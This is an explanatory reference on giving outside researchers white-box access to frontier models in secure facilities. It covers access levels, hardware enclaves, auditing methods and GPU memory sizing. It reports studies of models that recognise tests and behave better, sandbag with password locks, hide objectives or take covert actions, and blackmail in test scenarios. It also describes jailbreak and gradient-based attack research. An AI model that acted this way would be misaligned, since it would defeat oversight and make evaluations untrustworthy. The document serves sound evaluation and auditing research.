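# Compute and tooling for white-box AI safety research inside secure facilities

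## What white-box access and an isolated facility are

White-box AI safety research examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Researchers read the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, alter those numbers, or train the model further and see how its behaviour changes. This work needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and the companies behind the most capable systems rarely share them with outsiders. An isolated facility is one proposed way to give outsiders access. It is a guarded site whose computers have no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), where visiting researchers work on a model and leave without a copy of it.

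### One token's path through a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because the company published the model's weights in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and an internal width of 7,168.

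Suppose the token is "bank". The model looks it up in a table and retrieves a vector, here a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. In the textbook design a layer makes two such additions:

h′ = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)
h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" three words before it. The feed-forward step uses only the one vector. It multiplies the vector by a grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies again. After the last layer, a final multiplication produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software rescales the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

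Real models differ from this picture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that layers in Kimi K3 also read the residual streams of earlier layers directly. An analysis tool that assumes the plain running sum would therefore need adapting.

The weights stay the same across inputs, but the model computes new activations, which are intermediate numbers, for each input. Researchers most often read the activations in the residual stream. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect what the model is representing. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs.

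Gradients require a second pass, from the output back to the input. The researcher first picks a quantity to measure, the loss L, such as how improbable the model found the correct next token. Software then works backwards through the layers and computes, for each weight w, how much L would change if w moved slightly. That rate of change, ∂L/∂w, is the gradient. Training repeats one small correction an enormous number of times:

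w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The same backward pass can also yield gradients for activations or for the input, which is how an auditor searches efficiently for a prompt that makes the model fail.

### Total and active parameters, and the units for counting them

In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers hold many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes the routing. The router turns the token's 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert, adds an expert-specific correction to each, and selects the top 16. The layer compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, sends these to the 16 experts, and weights each expert's output by its score. Two shared experts also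 process every token.

Nearly all of the model's weights are in its routed experts. Each routed expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million in all. There are 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers (one further layer is dense), for a total of about 2.72 trillion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, listed on the model card. Each token uses only 16 routed experts per layer, or roughly 49 billion weights across all 92 layers. Attention, the shared experts and the remaining parts bring that up to the card's figure of 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total.

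The two figures can change independently. When the developers of A.X K2, a model built for a South Korean government project, increased its routed experts from 192 to 256, its total parameters grew to 688 billion while its active parameters stayed at 33 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). All the experts must be in memory because the next token may need any of them, but the computation per token depends only on the active parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A specification therefore needs to give both numbers.

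Memory here means GPU memory, the fast memory attached to the processors (GPUs) that run AI models. It is usually measured in gigabytes. A node is one server, usually with four or eight GPUs. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so an eight-GPU node running for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours.

The memory the weights need depends on numerical precision. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Moonshot AI released the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights that November. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that its weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.4 at 4 bits. At 8 bits they would fill 2.8. Lower precision saves memory by rounding the parameters, which slightly changes the model, so a researcher who cares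 about exact activations has to know which version the facility is running.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means sending a model inputs and seeing only its outputs. Grey-box access adds partial access to the internals, such as token probabilities, selected activations or a fine-tuning service. White-box access means full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to change them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on these distinctions, the information evaluators get about the model and the time they have with it. The paper matches the levels, in order, to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

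| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; checkpoints from training; versions without refusal training; safety filters on or off | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, token log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
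| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to the safety filters | AL1, plus a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them | More than 20 business days |

A contract that specifies only "AL2" or "AL3" may leave out access that a research team needs. Charnock and colleagues count inner activations as a possible part of grey-box access, but their AL2 list omits them, so a team that wants to train probes should ask for AL3 or name activations explicitly. The AL3 list includes a description of the training data but not the data itself. Controlled querying of datasets is in the paper's wider list of possible disclosures, and a facility meant for research on training data would have to specify it separately. The levels were designed for evaluations around a model's release. Twenty business days is long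 for such an evaluation (outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5) but very short for a research programme.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale with a similar abbreviation, "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grades how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Deeper access is only one factor in a high AAL.

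*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that, for most purposes, white-box access does not require handing over the weights. The paper coined the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which researchers can run any analysis on a model's internals but cannot copy the weights. In its comparison of techniques, this arrangement supports everything that full white-box access does, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning, except copying the weights. The paper mainly considers remote access through an interface to the developer's servers, and it treats researchers hosted on a secure site as having white-box access outright. An isolated facility combines on-site access with the restriction on copying. Researchers inside may do anything the site's rules permit, but every file or result must pass export review before it leaves,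 to prevent the weights from getting out.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, training settings, and the results of the developer's internal tests. Examining the weights cannot replace this access, which is useful even for work on the model itself. For example, fine-tuning a large model depends on settings that its developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and a visitor without them has to search for them again.

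Outsiders have had little of this access so far. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say that some evaluators receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, though these tend to have deep ties to the developer, for instance as its employees. The two accounts are compatible if "external" means independent of the developer.

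### Two things called an enclave

Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep weights private. Training a model takes a very large investment, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven categories of risk from outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the evaluation it was meant for. It includes state-sponsored actors among those who might exploit such openings. Proposals for giving researchers access despite these risks often rely on an "enclave", a word with two unrelated meanings.

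An enclave can mean a physical place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, describes "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Any system that needs direct access to the weights runs in one, including systems for interpretability and fine-tuning. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single physical facility. Only tested and signed code may run in it, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. The standard is intended to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

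The other kind is a processor mode, which this reference calls a hardware enclave (also known as confidential computing or a trusted execution environment). The chip encrypts the memory it is using and issues a signed statement of which software is running. Trask and colleagues explain that this protects against an untrustworthy computer owner, such as a cloud company that might read a customer's data or secretly run a different program from the one requested. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection fails if the manufacturer and the computer's owner collude.

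An isolated facility and a hardware enclave serve different purposes, and neither can replace the other. Walls, guards and an air gap keep thieves from stealing the weights and visitors from carrying them out on a storage device, but they give a visiting researcher no proof that the model on the machines is the one the company deploys. A hardware enclave can supply evidence of this, but it is much weaker against someone with physical access to the chip. The SL5 draft says that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that these environments were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chip-level protection as a further layer inside its guarded sites.

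A hardware enclave does not imply white-box access either. In Trask and colleagues' pilot, evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave and received aggregate scores. This hid the test questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators, but in the terms used above it was a black-box test. From here on, "isolated facility" means the guarded site, and "enclave" always appears with a qualifier.

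### Why share a site

A developer could build such a site for its own guests. The case for an international one rests partly on cost and partly on trust. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketched an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would obtain models by agreement with developers. Pooling money makes sense when the models are too large for most universities to run. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that rival states could both trust a jointly built cluster, whereas neither would have that trust when working on the other's machines. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes guarded rooms of the kind governments use for classified material. Academics could study frontier models there, provided that the rooms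 contain or connect to enough hardware.

The hard part is getting developers to supply their models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* acknowledges that they may refuse because participants might copy the weights or learn enough about a model's design to reproduce it. It suggests a partial solution. Some safety research needs only ordinary query access, and interpretability research, which does need weights, may not need those of the newest and most sensitive models. The more research can be done in these ways, the less an isolated facility has to do and the easier it becomes to persuade a developer to supply a model.

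## Deciding which research needs the model's internals

An isolated facility is expensive to build and slow to work in, so a project belongs there only if nothing simpler would answer its question. Whoever screens the proposals can ask three things of each one:

1. Would black-box access answer the research question?
2. If not, would a grey-box service do, for instance token probabilities or fine-tuning through the developer's own interface?
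3. If not, would an open-weight model serve instead of the proprietary one?

A project needs the facility if the answer is no every time.

The researcher's field gives a rough first guess at whether a project needs the model's internals. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recorded how researchers accessed the models studied in 66 AI safety papers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied entirely on an API, the interface that lets a program send queries to a developer's servers, but none of the 25 interpretability papers did. Of those 25, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine used open models, and two used several types of access. In almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment methods, the researchers fine-tuned a model.

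These counts show what access researchers had, which differs somewhat from what they needed. Company researchers mostly studied in-house models, while academics mostly used open models and APIs. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said access determined which projects they took on. The claim a project hopes to support is a better guide to whether it needs the model's internals than its research field is.

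### Would black-box access answer the question?

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. The two sides mostly agree on what black-box methods can do but disagree about what an audit is for.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has so many possible inputs that an evaluator has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger). O'Neil replies that she does not guess, but collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. That is a good answer for a system already in use, but a model awaiting release has no such data,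 and harms that are rare but severe may not appear in the records.

O'Neil agrees that black-box access prevents an auditor from testing components separately, such as a model without its output filter, and gives little help in repairing a fault, but she denies that either limitation matters. In her view, an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and engineers can find out why. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. Casper and colleagues call black-box explanations of a system's decisions unreliable, but O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, whatever access the auditor has.

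The remaining disagreement, over whether passing tests is enough, matters most for frontier models. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. O'Neil says an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. Her argument holds if behaviour under test is a fair sample of behaviour in use, but even consistent passes prove little if the system acts differently during tests or has an ability that no test happens to bring out.

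O'Neil's approach therefore suits audits of deployed decision systems, such as checking whether Black patients fared worse under the health-care algorithm she mentions. Casper and colleagues' argument applies to audits that look for worst-case behaviour, dormant abilities or deception in general-purpose models before release.

White-box access gives auditors exact gradients at once, whereas many black-box attacks have to estimate them from large numbers of queries. An auditor with access to activations can also attack the model by altering them directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through text. Internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect cases in which it didn't. If no classifier could recover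 the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence, although the classifiers might have failed because they were poor.

Black-box experiments, which don't need the model's activations, can still establish causes when the suspected cause is in the input. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, researchers studied why the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reported wrongdoing after reading a file about surveillance. When they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the whistleblowing rate dropped from 65% to zero.

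### Models that recognise tests

O'Neil's condition fails if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) bases its case for access on it. Apollo tests frontier models for deception on behalf of developers, so it would be one of the organisations receiving the access it recommends.

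In an anti-scheming project that Apollo ran with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions, roughly meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo does not explain why the two baselines differ, so each rate is best compared with its own baseline.

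According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the report published with the model), the model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic found signs in the model's activations that it was aware of being tested but didn't say so in 6.5% of cases, about eight times as many. It used probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, and an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words.

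Anthropic's researchers describe a newer version of the verbaliser, the natural language autoencoder, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. One model turns an activation into a text description, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The researchers used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it revealed cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested but had not said so. Apollo cites a rate of 16% from this method. These percentages depend on the reliability of the methods used to measure them. The autoencoder's training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and such descriptions can still be false. Probes may pick up the format of test prompts instead of any awareness of testing, a problem that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*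 (2026) discusses.

Of the two results Apollo presents as reasons for white-box access, only the Mythos Preview measurement required activations. The o3 experiment required access to the model's raw reasoning and the ability to edit it, which a developer could offer as a grey-box service.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

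Evaluators can address evaluation awareness without access to a model's internals by making tests harder to recognise. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried this in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It built simulated coding sessions and asked models to tell them apart from real ones. All the models did little better than chance. The institute still lists evaluation awareness as a complication in its results, and it had full written reasoning for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. A model that fails to sort transcripts when asked may still have the kind of unverbalised awareness that Anthropic measured.

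A plain instruction may also work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contained a marker sensitive to signs of evaluation. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, while steering vectors reduced it less. That result comes from one specially trained model, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that editing the prompt is less effective in larger models, which are the ones a facility would hold.

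Steering is the main white-box response to evaluation awareness. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* showed that steering could suppress it, again in a model trained for the purpose. Anthropic has applied the idea to its own products. According to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov's shortform*, inhibiting a vector built from the contrast between testing and conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random control vectors had much smaller effects. The controls matter because any sufficiently large disturbance might change a model's behaviour.

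Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute got a different result when they repeated the steering procedure on GLM-5, a large open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, vectors unrelated to testing changed the rate of blackmail as much as the targeted ones did. One of the unrelated vectors came from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The team still thought that Anthropic had probably detected real changes in behaviour under test. Even so, a steering result deserves little confidence without a good range of controls.

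### What the auditing games found

Auditing games are a more direct way to compare access levels. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it with a fixed set of tools.

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward signal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and notes that human players cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. A handful of teams is also too few to show how much each tool contributed.

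*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed how capable they were. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they still had the ability they were hiding. The red team also gave models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

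The blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. It then had 80 more person-hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a weaker model. Probes did better. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests, but the planted oddities also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to decide when to trust them. Fine-tuning each model on correct answers to the test itself worked best, and a single example restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This sometimes improved honest models too, so it removes sandbagging more reliably than it identifies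 it. Other kinds of training, including training on tests where the model was not holding back, did not work.

The best tool in this game was supervised fine-tuning on a few examples, which a grey-box service can provide. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. They also had only ten models across the trial and final games, and only one blue team.

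Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

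| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without a second model to generate varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

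White-box tools helped only on the easier models. When Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models taught through conversations, the difference was under one point. With the stronger training against confession, the agent scored between three and four points lower when it used white-box tools. Steering towards honesty hurt results throughout, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

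Individual cases were more mixed than the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Using one, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone and 15 of 16 with black-box tools. In another case, the autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, which were directly relevant to a model's habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent did not make the connection. Better investigators might learn more from the same features. However, the implanted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that developed during ordinary training.

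The two studies seem to disagree about black-box methods, probably because the hidden flaws they examine affect the model's outputs differently. Every AuditBench behaviour appears in the model's answers to some prompt, so an investigator who tries enough varied prompts will find it. A sandbagger that imitates a weaker model gives the answers a weaker model would give, so more sampling doesn't expose it, and the investigator has to look inside the model or train it. Projects that study flaws of this kind have the strongest case for deeper access.

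The successful black-box tools require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A chat window does not provide this control, so an agreement for black-box access should name it explicitly.

### Would a grey-box service do?

Much of the research that can't be done with black-box access needs only one specific operation on the model. Token probabilities show directly how likely an answer was, while sampling can only estimate this from many runs. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations worked best in the sandbagging game. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. A developer can run all of these operations on its own servers.

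Some interpretability work can run there too. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, as long as the service accepts the researcher's code and returns the result. The same is true of ablation, which means setting part of a model to zero and watching what changes. Casper and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and submit them to run on the real one.

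A service is not enough when researchers cannot say in advance which operations they will need. This is common in exploratory work on a model's mechanisms, where they choose each measurement based on the last result. A service also has to refuse some requests for security reasons, so researchers must negotiate every unusual request with the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's internal width, and Casper and colleagues warn that certain products of weights and activations might allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights.

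Apollo Research asks developers to offer outside evaluators a "steerable endpoint", a version of the model that lets them suppress evaluation awareness as the developer does. The endpoint should accept vectors that the evaluators supply. If it applies only the developer's own vector, evaluators cannot run controls, and the GLM-5 result suggests that without controls they cannot tell what the steering did.

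Missing information can spoil grey-box work even when the interface is good. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that APIs omit basic facts about the model. The report mentions a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of training, and learned after publication that the model had never received that training.

### Would an open-weight model serve instead?

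A stand-in model is an open-weight model that researchers use outside the facility to develop and test their methods. Whether a stand-in is enough depends on what the research is about.

Research on methods can usually be done on an open model. Both AuditBench and the final sandbagging game used Llama 3.3 70B, and their lessons about tools required no proprietary model. Attack research can often start outside the secure facility too. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient-based search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. If the attack transfers, the closed model has a weakness. But a failed transfer proves very little, so showing that the closed model resists attack still requires access to its own gradients.

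For a claim about one particular proprietary model, such as whether this version is sandbagging, no stand-in will do.

The decision is difficult when research makes claims about models in general, where the stand-in's size and origin both matter. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees were already worried about size in 2023. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models, and one saw little point in studying how a model performs a task it performs badly. Open models have since grown to the size of Kimi K3, so a capable stand-in now exists for much of this work, but a small one can still mislead researchers.

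Evaluation awareness is a useful test of whether results from small models carry over to large ones, because several groups have measured it in open models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the signal did not grow steadily with model size, and it was strongest in later layers of small models and earlier layers of large ones. A team that used a small model to choose which layer to probe would probably choose the wrong one for a large model. Interventions do not carry over well either. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that steering fails in smaller models, where prompt editing works better, and that the relative strengths of the two methods reverse as models grow.

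Even a large stand-in model may not show the behavior being studied if it comes from the wrong developer. When the evaluation company Neo Research gave several big Chinese models a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on its measure of evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The whistleblowing study found a similar gap, with Kimi K2.5 often reporting the wrongdoing and DeepSeek v3.2 never doing so. The UK AI Security Institute's work on blackmail also suggests that size alone is not enough. GLM-5 showed signs of gaming the test, while Kimi K2.5 blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it mentioned being tested.

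*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and responding to steering are only weakly related in open models, though it examined behaviour changes in depth in only one model. A stand-in that matches the proprietary model at detecting tests may therefore still differ in the behaviour that a safety evaluator cares about.

A sensible rule is to develop the method on a large open model, repeat it on a second one from another developer, and request time on the proprietary model only for the final measurement. If the results differ between the two open models, the project has a good case for access to the proprietary model inside the secure facility.

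### What the EU's code of practice asks for

European rules may settle some of these questions for the developer. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks, including loss of control over a model. According to Apollo Research, it also requires evaluators to minimise the chance that a model deceives them during the test, for instance by sandbagging. Adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits.

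The code entitles outside evaluators to "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the current "state of the art". Apollo argued four months later that the state of the art already includes activations and steerable endpoints. It wants outside evaluators to have whatever the developer's own team relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. Evaluation awareness is the main reason for the difference. The unverbalised cases in Mythos Preview favour Apollo's reading for loss-of-control tests, but they are not relevant to testing whether a model knows a piece of dangerous chemistry. Brundage and colleagues similarly would match access for audits in general to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it is meant to give.

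The code gives designers little help with computing power. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires adequate resources and staff for evaluators, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A designer can't derive a number of GPUs from "adequate" and has to work it out from the methods that the facility will support.

The table below applies the three questions to common kinds of project. "De facto white-box" covers both an isolated facility and a sufficiently flexible remote service. The last column shows whether an open model could replace the proprietary one.

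| Research question | Method | Least access that suffices | Open-weight model instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a deployed system treat some groups worse? | Statistics on past decisions | Black-box, plus deployment records | No |
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour that appears in its answers? | Automated search with varied prompts | Black-box, with control over the exact input text | For developing the search |
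| Does it write that it is being tested? | Reading its reasoning | Black-box, with raw reasoning | No |
| Does that reasoning change its behaviour? | Removing or inserting passages | Grey-box: editable reasoning | For the general effect |
| Is it holding back on a capability test? | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers | Grey-box: supervised fine-tuning | For developing the method |
| Does it recognise tests without saying so? | Probes; activation verbalisers | Grey-box if the service runs the evaluator's probes; de facto white-box to train a verbaliser | For developing the tools, on a large model |
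| Would it behave worse if it did not recognise the test? | Steering, with control vectors | Grey-box if the service accepts the evaluator's vectors; otherwise de facto white-box | For developing the method, on a large model |
| Which inputs make it fail worst? | Gradient-based search | De facto white-box | To find attacks, but not to show that none exist |
| Can further training remove its safeguards? | Fine-tuning attack | Grey-box for ordinary fine-tuning; de facto white-box for a custom loss | For developing the attack |
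| Which internal mechanism produces a behaviour? | Sparse autoencoders; ablation | De facto white-box | Yes, if the claim is about models in general |
| Did a behaviour come from the training data? | Searching the datasets | Outside-the-box: controlled queries of the data | Only if its developer published the data |

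## Running a frontier model and reading or steering its activations

Reading or changing a model's activations requires a running copy of the model, so a facility first needs enough GPU memory to hold one. Three things share that memory:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + cache + working space

The weights usually take up the most memory. The cache stores what the model has already computed about the text so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Working space holds temporary results, the software's buffers and anything the researcher adds.

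A model with 744 billion parameters, roughly the size of GLM-5, needs 744 GB for its weights when they are stored at 8 bits each. A node of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB for the cache and working space. At 16 bits, the weights alone need 1,488 GB, so the model requires a second node.

A model with 1 trillion parameters still fits on one node at 8 bits, but only 128 GB remains, or 16 GB per GPU. At 16 bits, its weights fill 2,000 of the 2,256 GB on two nodes. A hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters would need five nodes at 8 bits. At 16 bits, its 10,000 GB of weights would fit on nine nodes, but the remaining 2 GB or so per GPU would be too little to work with, so it would need ten.

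The cache is harder to estimate because it depends on the model's design. In a standard transformer, each layer saves two vectors per token, a key and a value, which it reads when processing later tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, each vector has 1,024 two-byte numbers and there are 80 layers, so one token takes 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB. Twelve such conversations at once would take 393 GB, more than the 384 GB left over in the first example.

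Newer designs store far less in the cache. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 69 attention layers of one kind and 24 of another. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* identifies the 69 as linear attention layers, which keep a fixed-size summary regardless of text length, so only the other 24 have a cache that grows with the text. Whoever writes a specification should therefore ask the developer for the cache size per token.

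Research tools can also take up GPU memory that the cache could use. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system for running interpretability tools inside vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs, sparse autoencoders occupied 11.5 GB on each GPU. Turning them off and giving that memory back to the cache let the system handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

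### Choosing a size to plan for

Developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so the largest open-weight models are the best available guide to them. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new releases on his blog, lists the open-weight models' parameter counts and the sizes of their published files. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Model | Total parameters | Published files | Bytes per parameter |
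|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 0.53 |
| Hy4 Preview | 770 billion | 1.56 TB | 2.03 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.51 TB | 2.01 |

Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as Hy4 but takes up the same amount of memory, because Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 at roughly 4 bits per weight and Tencent published Hy4 at 16. A facility that plans from parameter counts alone could misjudge the memory it needs by a factor of four.

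In October 2026 Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as Kimi K3, scored 55 on a general capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These scores are weak evidence of how big the closed models are. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same index in August, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which have 28 and 63 times as many parameters. The facility's designers therefore need the actual parameter count from the developer, in confidence if necessary. Until they have it, 2.8 trillion is a reasonable planning size and 5 trillion a cautious one.

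The table below gives the smallest practical number of eight-GPU H200 nodes for one copy.

| Parameters | Precision | Weights | Nodes | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 billion | 8 bits | 744 GB | 1 | 384 GB |
| 744 billion | 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 2 | 768 GB |
| 1 trillion | 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 1 (tight) | 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 2 | 256 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 2 | 856 GB |
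| 2.8 trillion | 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 3 | 584 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 6 | 1,168 GB |
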